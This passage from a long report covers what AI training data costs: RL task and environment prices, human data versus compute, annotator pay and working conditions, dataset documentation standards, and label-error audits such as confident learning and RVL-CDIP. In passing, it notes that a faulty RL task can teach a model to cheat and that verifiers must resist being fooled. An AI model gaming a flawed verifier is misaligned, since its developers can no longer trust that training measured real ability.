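Some projects publish their total cost. For *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), students, crowdworkers and staff at annotation companies recorded themselves doing everyday tasks on their own computers. They collected about 22,000 tasks in six months, at a reported cost of about $32,000, or $1.45 per task.

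The annotators received about $20,000 of this. A model then wrote out the reasoning behind each step at $0.60 per task, or another $13,200. These two costs add up to slightly more than the total, so the total can't include much else. But the team also built a recording program for three operating systems, checked every task by hand and screened the recordings for private information. Other budgets must have covered most of that work.

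A team collecting similar data might come close to $1.45 per task by reusing the public recording program, but it would pay far more if it had to build its own. The total may also leave out donated work, because the AI company Moonshot AI annotated the tasks for one operating system and let the dataset's team release 5,000 of them.

### Prices for agent training tasks

Demonstrations like these are much cheaper than tasks for reinforcement learning, which need a working environment and a verifier that a model can't easily fool. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published prices from Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at environment startups and AI developers.

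| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

Several interviewees agreed on the price range for ordinary tasks, but the $300,000 figure for copying a website came from one person. Buyers need to know whether a quote includes the environment. One copied website may support hundreds of tasks, so a copy that costs $300,000 and supports 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Coding environments often contain only one task, but they are cheaper to set up.

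The developer also pays for the computing used to train on each task. Barber and Denain repeat an estimate of $2,400 from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. It comes from multiplying four assumptions:

1. A model produces 500,000 tokens in one attempt at a task, which cost $7.50 at $15 per million.
2. It makes 64 attempts in each training run, which brings the cost to $480.
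3. The developer uses the task in five runs, which brings it to $2,400.

This was a forecast made in August 2025 by founders of Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks. Attempts then averaged about 100,000 tokens, which would make the total $480. The founders used $15, the retail price of a model called Grok 4, because they reasoned that a developer could have sold the same computing to customers. If a developer valued tokens at $3 per million instead, the total would also be $480, even with the longer attempts.

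Erdil and colleagues use the estimate to argue for expensive tasks. If a developer is going to spend $2,400 on computing for a task, saving a few hundred dollars by using a lower-quality task makes little sense. The argument is sound if models learn more from expensive tasks, but Erdil and colleagues offer no measurements of that, and their company benefits if buyers believe it.

Faulty tasks raise the effective cost further. Suppose a developer buys 100 tasks at $500 each and spends $2,400 on computing for each one, or $290,000 in all. If 20 of the tasks are faulty, the cost per sound task rises from $2,900 to $3,625. Most of the extra $725 is wasted computing. A check that caught all 20 before training would save $48,000 of computing, so it would be worth up to $480 for each task bought. This estimate counts only the wasted money, but a faulty task can also teach the model to cheat.

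More recent reports give hourly rates and totals instead of prices per task. *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean survey of data prices, cites a rate of $75 to $200 or more for an hour of expert judgment from Mercor, a company that supplies the experts. At those rates, $500 buys between two and a half and seven hours, which is not much time to write a task, solve it and test the verifier. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. There is no separate estimate for spending on environments.

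### Does human data cost more than compute?

Published estimates of what data costs relative to computing differ widely. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang found that the combined estimated 2024 revenue of companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Barber and Denain reach nearly the opposite conclusion about environments. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over a year, while projections put OpenAI's research computing for 2026 at about $19 billion.

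The two comparisons have almost nothing in common:

| | Zhu and Kang | Barber and Denain |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | Revenue of labelling companies | One developer's possible spending on environments |
| Computing | Final training runs of released models | All research and development at another developer |
| Period | 2024 | 2025 to 2026 |
| Result | Human data costs about 3 times as much | Computing costs about 19 times as much |

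The comparison between the costs of human data and computing depends most on which computing is counted. The final training run produces the released model, after many experiments and abandoned models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs made up 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If similar shares applied across Zhu and Kang's models, human data would have cost between 0.3 and 0.7 times as much as all research computing, compared with 3.1 times as much as the final training runs alone.

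That conversion is rough. Labelling companies also serve customers other than the developers of those models, so their revenue overstates spending on human labour. It also leaves out annotators whom developers employ directly. Still, Scale AI's entire revenue for 2024 was about $870 million, while OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research computing that year.

One of Zhu and Kang's two examples from smaller projects is the model MiniMax-M1, whose reinforcement learning took about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples. At an assumed $100 each, the training examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. But nobody reported paying that price, and at less than $3.57 each they would have cost less than the computing. OpenCUA's annotators received about 91 cents per task, although recording a visit to a shopping site takes less skill than writing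 a hard mathematics problem with a checked answer.

Anthropic's public filing shows that it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $1 billion a year it had discussed spending on environments is about an eighteenth of that spending at an annual rate, though the filing's figure probably includes running models for customers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company expects its computing bill to grow much further.

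For the largest developers, computing almost certainly costs more than human data when experiments are included, though human data may still cost more than the final training run alone. For a small team fine-tuning an existing model, computing can be so cheap that the data costs more. Zhu and Kang's other example, a model for writing database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 training examples, which would have cost $600 even at $1 each.

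### Paying the people who wrote the training text

All these comparisons treat pretraining text as nearly free because developers copy most of it from the web. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the text from scratch. It assumes that a person writes 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This comes to about $2.14 per 1,000 words, or $150 for a novel.

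They applied this rate to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was between 10 and 1,000 for most models, about 300 for GPT-4, and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. At the same rate, Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion tokens would cost about $11 billion, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

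The rate is deliberately low. This method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. Few developers could afford even the low rate. Kandpal and Raffel compared the bill with annual revenue at ten organisations and found that it exceeded 10% of revenue at eight and total revenue at three.

The arithmetic can be right even if developers don't owe this much. The method measures the cost of replacing the text, but no one would commission billions of forum posts, and people wrote most of them for their own reasons. Several developers also train on the same pages, so those developers could share the cost. Existing text sells for far less. Lee cites reports that Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. But Reddit receives that money, so the price doesn't show what the people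 who wrote the posts would have accepted.

The ratios also depend on what counts as the cost of a model. Kandpal and Raffel compare the cost of the text with the cost of the hardware, energy and, for some models, staff used in training. If final runs are about a tenth of research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, including the rest would lower a ratio of 300 to about 30, and the text would still be by far the largest expense.

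Distributing the money would be another problem. If the plumber's answer about bleeding a radiator was 150 words long, the plumber would earn 32 cents for it. Finding the plumber, checking the claim and sending the payment could easily cost more than that. Kandpal and Raffel point out that most web pages have no machine-readable record of who wrote them, and they call for a record that could also be used to direct payments. They also suggest collecting text from people who opt in, and training with methods that need less text.

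### What the work costs the workers

Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates that annotation pays about $1 to $50 an hour, and specialists can earn more. OpenCUA's reported spending of $20,000 and its pace of ten tasks an hour imply pay of about $9 an hour, or more if the $20,000 excludes the tasks that Moonshot AI annotated. Hartmann's rate of £15 was very high for crowdworkers on Prolific.

Projects also differ in who pays for mistakes. Hartmann bore the whole cost of the discarded work. In the video project, annotators pay for the extra time reviewers spend on their errors, so their earnings fall from about $14 an hour at best to $6 at worst. This encourages care, and annotators can appeal, but someone who happens to get difficult videos may earn less for the same effort.

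Hourly rates usually leave out unpaid time. The video project's selection exams covered more than 150 videos, and most of the 600 applicants never reached the paid training. In a 2021 study, Toxtli, Suri and Savage tracked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for small online jobs. The workers spent a third of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks and writing to clients. Counting that time lowered their median pay from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour.

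Some annotators also have to read or watch disturbing material. In January 2023, *TIME* reported on Kenyan workers who had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, so that it could train a filter for such text. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. All four workers *TIME* interviewed said that the material had scarred them mentally and that the counselling was inadequate.

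Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, that it offered them individual counselling, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors. OpenAI said it took the mental health of its contractors' staff seriously and had understood that counselling was available. Even at Sama's highest figure, workers took home less than a third of what OpenAI paid. A dataset's budget should therefore list annotators' pay, counselling and the supplier's fee as separate items.

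## Writing documentation that others can use

The broadband company did not budget for documentation. The half page that the analyst wrote in an afternoon is enough for someone to open the file, but not to judge whether the data suits a particular purpose.

### The main formats

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed data statements for collections of language. A system trained on one group's language may work badly for another's, so users need to know who the speakers were. The datasheets of Gebru and colleagues, from the same year, cover data of any kind. Other formats are shorter, or are meant for software as well as people:

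| Format | What the maker records | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Data statement | The speakers, their language varieties and situation, the annotators, and why the maker chose these texts | Researchers, buyers and regulators who need to know whose language the data represents |
| Datasheet | Answers to about 50 questions, from motivation to maintenance | The makers themselves, then anyone choosing a dataset |
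| Data card | A shorter selection of similar facts | People browsing a repository |
| Nutrition label | Key facts, statistics and charts | People comparing datasets quickly |
| Croissant file | Name, licence, files and columns, in fixed fields | Programs that find, load and check data |
| Croissant's responsible-AI extension | Limitations, biases, personal data, uses and sources, in fixed fields | The same programs, and reviewers |

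*A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) revised the data statement, which now has 15 parts. One is a summary of 60 to 100 words that can also go into papers and the documentation of any system trained on the data. The guide recommends that someone outside the project interview the dataset's makers, treating each part as a question, to find out how much detail readers need. It also tells makers to state what they don't know, because a reader can't tell whether a blank field means the information is unknown, irrelevant or forgotten.

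Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. An early draft grouped the legal and ethical questions together, but product teams tended to avoid them, so the researchers moved each question to the stage of the work it concerned. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, such as whether the dataset's makers had notified the people in the data.

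Data cards and nutrition labels cover less, so they are easier to fit into a company's existing routines. Google published a data card with Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs. The nutrition label, named after the one on packaged food, includes charts that a program can generate from the data, such as plots of one variable against another.

A Croissant file uses JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read. It lists where each file is and what type of data each column holds, so a program can load the dataset without anyone having to work out its layout.

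Different readers need different documentation. Partnership on AI's *Preliminary Synthesized Documentation Suggestions* recommends more technical detail for engineers and a short text for the public. It warns that a cumbersome document may serve only to protect the builder from liability. A dataset maker can put a short summary on the download page, with links to a full datasheet and a Croissant file.

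### Who asks for documentation

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a Croissant file with every dataset submitted to its track on evaluations and datasets. In 2026 it also made part of the responsible-AI extension compulsory, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced in May. Authors must complete eight fields:

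- the data's limitations
- its biases
- any personal or sensitive information
- the uses for which there is evidence that it is valid
- its likely social impact
- whether any of it is synthetic
- the datasets it came from
- how people or programs collected, cleaned and labelled it

Leaving these out can be grounds for rejection. An earlier version of the NeurIPS rules listed 20 fields, including separate fields for annotators' demographics and the number of annotations per item. The final list is easier to complete but has no separate field for either. It is too early to know whether the requirement will improve documentation, and the 2022 annotation checklist had no clear immediate effect.

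Four repositories (Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML) generate a Croissant file automatically, but they fill in only the core fields. None of these fields records where the data came from, so even a dataset of unknown origin, such as the stroke table on Kaggle, can have a valid core file.

Standards bodies are at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes "zero drafts", early texts that it hands over to the committees that set standards. In a 2025 outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets*, NIST asked reviewers which parts of its templates should be required. The fuller draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (July 2026), has a basic dataset template with seven fields. Only the field that identifies the dataset is compulsory, so a document with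 no other information would meet the standard.

The draft also has a stricter "default profile", which requires a short description, a version number for the documentation and some information about the dataset's contents and provenance. If the dataset has a defined task, the profile also requires an assessment of the data's quality. It only recommends details of sources and annotators, so a document could meet the profile without naming any sources. The draft is this flexible because it is meant to work for any organization and any type of data.

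NIST took comments until 16 September 2026. It plans to give the final text to the American committee that works with ISO and IEC, the main international standards organizations, which may then change or decline it. Any resulting standard would be voluntary, unlike the public summaries of training data that some laws now require.

### A record for the customer messages

Suppose the analyst had spent that afternoon writing a record based loosely on these formats. Most fields need only facts the analyst already has:

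| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Customer messages, version 1.0; this record, version 1.0 |
| Purpose | To train a model that sends each message to one of four queues: billing, faults, cancellations or everything else |
| Contents | 5,000 messages in English, each with one queue label; 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing |
| Source and dates | The company's web form, January to March |
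| Terms and personal data | Internal use only; the messages contain names and account numbers |
| Not known | Customers' ages and first languages; how many messages have near-duplicates in both sets |
| Maintenance | The customer service supervisor is responsible, and should review the queues whenever the company launches a product |

The other three fields take more thought, and it is easy to fill them with phrases that would fit almost any dataset:

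| Field | Useless answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | "We cleaned and filtered the messages." | "From 41,200 messages, a script removed 6,300 that were not in English and 9,900 with fewer than five words, including plain cancellations such as 'cancel my contract'. We drew 5,000 of the remaining 25,000 at random." |
| Labels | "Trained annotators labelled the data, with high agreement." | "Two temporary workers labelled every message and agreed on 4,400 (88%, not corrected for chance). A supervisor settled the rest. On the second day we began counting price complaints as billing even if the customer threatened to leave. Nobody rechecked the first day's labels." |
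| Limitations | "The data may contain biases. Use with care." | "Don't use this to estimate how many customers cancel, because it leaves out short messages and everyone who telephones. Test scores will be too high, because near-duplicates appear in both sets." |

From the useful answers, a colleague who wants to predict cancellations would learn that the clearest cancellations are missing from the data, and could ask for the original export. Someone comparing two models would know to remove the near-duplicates first. The useless answers are hard to catch because they are vague enough to pass as true, and both versions of the record would score the same on a count of completed fields.

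### How complete documentation is

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* counted fields in this way for 100 datasets, 25 popular ones from each of Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and UCI, a long-running university collection. The researchers looked for 39 pieces of information, mostly based on the datasheet questions. Each scored 1 if the dataset's download page provided it and 0 if it didn't, and the researchers left out any that didn't apply. A dataset's score was the average, and very few datasets scored above 50%.

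| Information | Datasets that give it |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% |
| What each item represents | 92% |
| Licence or terms of use | 79% |
| How the makers collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| How they manage older versions | 0% |

The scoring was strict in some ways. Information in an accompanying paper did not count if the download page omitted it. Three of the 39 items were charts or statistical models like those in the nutrition label, and none of the 100 datasets had them. Without those items, a score of 50% would become about 54%. But a vague answer could count as much as a full one. The study also describes older habits, since it was first published in 2023 and posted online again in 2025.

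A repository's design seems to strongly affect what dataset creators report. All the datasets on OpenML and UCI listed a licence, but only 48% of those on Hugging Face did. All the UCI pages and 92% of the Hugging Face pages linked to papers that used the data, but none of the Kaggle or OpenML pages did. The researchers concluded that creators usually supply information when the site has a place for it.

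Newer figures from Hugging Face show no improvement on the questions that dataset makers tend to skip. In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the contents of 6,481 data cards into standard fields in August 2025. The cards were much more complete on technical details than on privacy, ethics and limitations. Cards for crowdsourced datasets tended to be less complete, although users of these datasets probably have the most reason to ask who did the labelling.

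People who use models often can't find out which datasets to look up. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 machine-readable lists of what went into models on Hugging Face. Only 39% of the lists contained any information about datasets. The share was 65% for models that cited a paper and 35% for the others. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports a lower figure, 7.1%, but it comes from a far larger sample and a single metadata field, so the two results don't conflict.

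In medical imaging, the biggest gap is in provenance. *VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) scored four widely used public datasets on 22 items, giving a full point for machine-readable information, half a point for information in another form, and none if it was missing.

| Dataset | Images | Provenance, out of 5 | Total, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI | Chest CT scans | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| BraTS | Brain MRI scans | 0.5 | 8.5 |
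| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 0 | 4.5 |
| Medical Segmentation Decathlon | Several types | 0 | 6.5 |

The provenance items are the annotator's identity and credentials, the tool, the date and any later review. The four datasets earned 1.5 of a possible 20 points on these items, or 8%, compared with 29% across all 22 items.

Muthu and Shalen were promoting their own standard, VIDS. The 22 items are its requirements, so any dataset that fully follows it scores 100%. Six of the items concern folders and descriptive files, which have little bearing on whether a hospital should trust the labels. Some provenance items also suit CheXpert poorly because a program extracted its labels from radiologists' reports. The scores therefore measure how closely the datasets match one proposed format, but it is still useful to know that none of the four fully records who labelled each image and when.

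The researchers also converted 100 of the LIDC-IDRI scans to their format. The original dataset keeps its readers anonymous, so the new record lists the annotator as "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel". It still passes all 21 of the standard's automatic checks. Muthu and Shalen acknowledge this weakness and say the standard ensures that quality is documented, not that it is good.

### Cost and automatic drafting

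Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet always takes time to write and may create legal risks for the organization, for example by revealing proprietary information. The time can be modest for a small dataset. Two full days of the analyst's work on the record, at $50 an hour, would add $800 to the $14,100 budget, or about 6%. A collection built from dozens of sources would cost much more to document. The maker also pays for documentation that mostly benefits later users.

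Software can produce part of the documentation. A pipeline can log its thresholds, dates and row counts as it runs, and a repository can generate the core Croissant fields. Gebru and colleagues nonetheless oppose automating datasheets, because answering the questions is meant to make people reflect on their plans and perhaps change them. That is a good reason for people to write about purpose, limitations and possible harm themselves, but it is a weaker reason to count rows by hand, which gives them little insight.

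Language models can also draft the text. Zhang and colleagues' system repeatedly searches a dataset's paper and web page for each field until it stops finding much that is new. If a field is still empty, it may fill it with information from the cards of similar datasets. The researchers compared the results with cards completed by people, scoring both from 1 to 5:

| Judges | Model-written data cards | Cards completed by people |
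|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.47 | 4.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.48 | 4.31 |
| First group of students | 3.34 | 3.59 |
| Second group of students | 2.74 | 3.70 |

The models used as judges preferred the cards written by a model, while the human judges preferred those completed by people. One of the judging models had written the model's cards. The human evaluation was small, with six students judging 50 data cards. The people who completed cards had seen machine-generated versions, so the results support having a model write a draft and a person correct it, but they don't show how well people do alone.

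Borrowing from similar cards is the riskiest part. The system never copies contact details, but it can infer a dataset's limitations from those of similar datasets. The customer messages lack short cancellations because of one script, which no other dataset's card would mention. In one published example of a model card, even the licence is marked as coming from similar cards, although listed licences are often wrong. The system labels borrowed text, but this helps only if users see the label and later copies keep it. Stronger models will probably find more of the information in a paper, but they can't recover decisions that were never recorded.

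### Records that are late or out of date

Many facts are hard to recover once a project has ended. Bender and colleagues point out that a team has to plan ahead to collect annotators' demographics, partly because an ethics board may need to approve it. Gebru and colleagues therefore ask dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each group of questions during the stage it covers. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend saving partial records at milestones. They also advise sharing the job among several people, which would have helped the broadband company when its analyst left.

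In their 2022 paper *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli and co-authors proposed documenting how data is produced instead of only describing the finished dataset. They worked with people who collect and label data at two outsourcing companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, and wanted the workers to help design the documentation.

At the broadband company, a production record would contain the original instructions, the supervisor's ruling on price complaints, and the date it took effect. If the two workers had been able to read and add to the record, one might have asked what to do about the previous day's labels. Such a record can contain details about workers or clients that a company shouldn't publish. The company would then publish only part of it, which fits Amironesei and Dunietz's expectation that internal documentation will often be more thorough than public documentation.

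Even a record written on time becomes outdated, and a longer one takes more work to keep current. Bender and colleagues recommend assigning version numbers to both the data and its statement, and updating them together. The NIST draft's default profile also requires a separate version number for the documentation, because a maker may find a mistake in the text when the data hasn't changed. Readers can use version numbers to check which data a record describes, though the numbers don't keep the record up to date. For data that changes constantly, such as a live stream, Gebru and colleagues suggest reporting the number of items per second instead of a total.

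### Facts about part of a dataset

A record usually describes the whole dataset, but users often need to know about one part of it. The 88% agreement figure covers all four queues, and agreement on cancellations could be far lower, as it was for the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH.

Bender and colleagues ask makers of a collection with distinct categories to describe each category separately in every relevant part of the data statement. NeurIPS requires a separate Croissant file for each dataset in a collection. Both rules help only with divisions the maker has thought of, and a maker can't separately describe every group that a future user might care about.

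Some information therefore belongs in the rows. According to the record for the customer messages, nobody rechecked the first day's labels, but a user can't correct them without knowing which ones they are. A column with the labelling date would solve this, and columns with each worker's original label would let anyone calculate agreement for a single queue. VIDS similarly keeps a small file beside each annotation. As with the plumber's answer, this only works if people who merge the data keep the extra columns.

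### Does documentation change decisions?

There is much less evidence on whether people use documentation than on whether it exists. In an experiment published in 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 participants a machine-learning task with a dataset that had deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud. The 11 who had a datasheet consulted it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. This suggests that a datasheet changes what people notice. But the group was small and the task artificial, so the experiment can't show how often people would open a datasheet at work, or choose different data because of it.

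*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) compares model cards on Hugging Face with the 2025 NIST outline. It ranks models by how many words their cards share with the outline and by number of downloads, then correlates the two rankings. The correlation was 0.31 for 16 models across the whole range of downloads, 0.33 for a sample of about 90 with moderate download numbers, and −0.04 for the most popular models.

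These correlations are weak, and with only 16 models, 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Counting shared words also favours long cards, whatever their quality. In a much larger sample, Zhang and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.26 between downloads and the completeness of data cards. In both studies, good documentation may have attracted users, but popular projects may also have had more money and more reason to write it.

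Researchers often use datasets that lack documentation, as the many published studies built on Kaggle's stroke and diabetes files show. A reviewer or journal that refused undocumented data would probably have had more effect than a better documentation template.

Answering the documentation questions could also improve a dataset before any user reads the answers, by leading the makers to change their plans. This was Gebru and colleagues' main aim for makers, but they gave no data on how often it happens. A repository could test the effect on users by showing a fuller record to a random half of its visitors and comparing which datasets each half downloads.

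## Auditing an existing dataset

Someone who inherits a poorly documented dataset has to examine the data itself. The steps of an audit work best in this order:

1. Find out how the makers assembled the data, because the source suggests which faults to look for.
2. Write down what each label means if the makers never did.
3. Check a random sample of labels to estimate the error rate.
4. Search for near-duplicates between the training set and the test set.
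5. Test for misleading cues, which are features that predict the label in this dataset but have nothing to do with the task.
6. Look for personal data, and remove it before sharing any corrected files.
7. Correct what can be corrected, then score existing models again to see how much the faults had affected the results.

### How many labels to check

The number of items to check depends on the expected error rate p and the acceptable margin of error d:

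n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

To estimate a label error rate near 10% to within 2 percentage points, an auditor needs a random sample of 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02², or about 865 items, where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If 87 of those items have wrong labels, the true rate is probably between 8% and 12%.

The size of the dataset has little effect on the sample needed unless the dataset is small. A collection of 400,000 items needs a sample of 863, and the broadband company's 5,000 messages need 738. Halving the margin of error to 1 point has a much larger effect, raising the sample to about 3,460.

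The estimate applies only to the dataset as a whole. If the dataset has 16 equal categories, a sample of 865 contains about 54 items from each. For a category with 31% wrong labels, the margin would be about 12 percentage points either way. The formula also accounts only for random sampling error, so a larger sample won't reveal a kind of labeling error that the reviewers overlook.

A sample also does not locate most of the individual errors. A dataset of 400,000 items with a 10% error rate has 40,000 wrong labels, and a sample of about 870 items would identify about 87 of them. To correct the rest, someone has to read every item or find a way to pick out suspicious ones. At 30 seconds an item, checking the sample takes about seven hours and checking the whole dataset takes more than 3,300 hours.

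### How confident learning works

Confident learning is a widely used way to pick out suspicious labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a procedure that works with any model that gives a probability for each label:

1. Divide the data into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict labels for the fourth. Repeat until every item has predictions from a model that did not train on it.
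2. For each label, take all the items that carry it and average the probabilities the model gave that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. For each item, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the likely true label. Leave out items that reach no threshold.
4. Count the items for each pair of given label and likely true label. Scale the counts up to include the items left out, which gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
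5. Rank the items by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the best alternative, and have people check the worst ones.

In an invented example, the threshold is 0.90 for billing and 0.60 for cancellations. Three customer messages all carry the label "billing":

| Message | Probability of billing | Probability of cancellation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.02 | Counted as billing |
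| B | 0.30 | 0.65 | Counted as a likely cancellation |
| C | 0.42 | 0.55 | Left out |

The model gives "cancellation" the highest probability for message C, but that probability is lower than usual for messages with that label. The thresholds differ because models are often more confident about some labels than others. Suppose 1,000 messages are labelled "billing", and the method counts 760 as billing and 40 as likely cancellations, leaving out 200. Scaling these counts up to a total of 1,000 gives 950 and 50, so about 50 of the billing labels are probably wrong.

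The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true category. Annotators may confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but a blurred photo of a leopard must be no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. The method also assumes that items truly in a category are more likely to carry its label than items from any other category are. Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if these assumptions hold and the model's probabilities are close enough to the ideal ones.

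Real datasets rarely meet all these conditions. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the errors the method flagged and those people recognized in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

The best-known use of confident learning is in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which used it to flag possible label errors in ten standard datasets of images, text and sound. Five crowdworkers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a random sample of the flagged items. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, the crowdworkers confirmed 51% of the flags.

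| Test set | Contents | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |

The average label error rate across all ten datasets was 3.3%, and the highest was about 10%, for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These are minimum figures because nobody had checked the labels that the method didn't flag. When experts examined a sample of the unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16%, which would raise the total for ImageNet to about 20%.

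More than half of those additional problems were images that fitted both the given label and the model's suggestion. If these count as correct, the experts' results imply an error rate of about 9%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports a similar rate of 11.1%, based on a later relabelling of all 50,000 images and accepting a label if it matches any object in the picture. Estimates for the same images range from 6% to 20%, depending on how many labels people checked and what they counted as wrong.

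The label errors barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the ranking nearly reversed on the images whose wrong labels the crowdworkers could correct. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the patterns in the labelling mistakes. These images are not a random sample of the errors, because one particular model helped to flag them. Still, companies whose data is messier than ImageNet could choose the wrong model by trusting the original labels.

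Newer methods compare the answers of many models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags questions that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker models do. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Guo examined the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong and found that 61% had a wrong label. These images are a good place to start checking, but they contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

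Guo's result also matters to anyone who builds a harder test by keeping the items that models fail. ImageNet-Hard was built this way, and 32% of the images it took from ImageNet have no correct label among their accepted answers.

### RVL-CDIP and the tobacco archive

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, published in October 2026, Larson and Leach checked every label in a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, memos, invoices and resumes. RVL-CDIP dates from 2015 and is the standard test for software that sorts documents. Of the 34 papers they surveyed, 23 used no other dataset for this task, and the best reported accuracy was 98.8%.

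The pages come from an archive of about seven million documents that tobacco companies released as a result of lawsuits and settlements in the United States. Lawyers needed to find particular documents in it, and nobody had selected the material for machine learning. Larson and Leach trace the main defects to this origin:

| How the archive came about | Defect in the dataset | Measured size |
|---|---|---|
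| Library staff probably assigned the categories, and the dataset's makers never defined them | Wrong labels | About 10.5% of pages |
| Some pages entered the archive more than once, and organizations reused the same forms | Near-duplicates in training | 35.2% of test pages |
| The companies stamped reference numbers on the pages for the lawsuits | Identification codes that reveal the category | 69% accuracy from the codes alone |
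| The companies had to hand over internal files, including personnel records | Personal data | 15,956 pages, or 4.0% |
| The documents concern one industry and date from before 2006 | Narrow coverage | Image models score 22 to 28 points lower on documents from other sources |

This is a good argument for starting an audit with provenance, although Larson and Leach already knew about the defects when they came up with the explanation. They call the idea that provenance predicts defects a hypothesis supported by one case.

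### Writing the criteria and checking every label

Larson and Leach first read 1,000 training pages from each category. Some kinds of document turned up in two categories. Scanned cheques, for instance, made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoices, so the new criteria assign cheques to budgets. The advertisement category included hundreds of placeholder pages for unavailable images, and all 45 classifiers trained on the original labels had learned to classify these pages as advertisements.

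Seven undergraduate volunteers then checked all 400,000 pages in batches of 1,000, each from a single category. They marked each label as right, wrong or unsure. The project leader reviewed every label marked "wrong" or "unsure", but only a sample of those marked "right". On a test batch of 1,500 pages from five categories, agreement was 0.74 on a version of the kappa scale.

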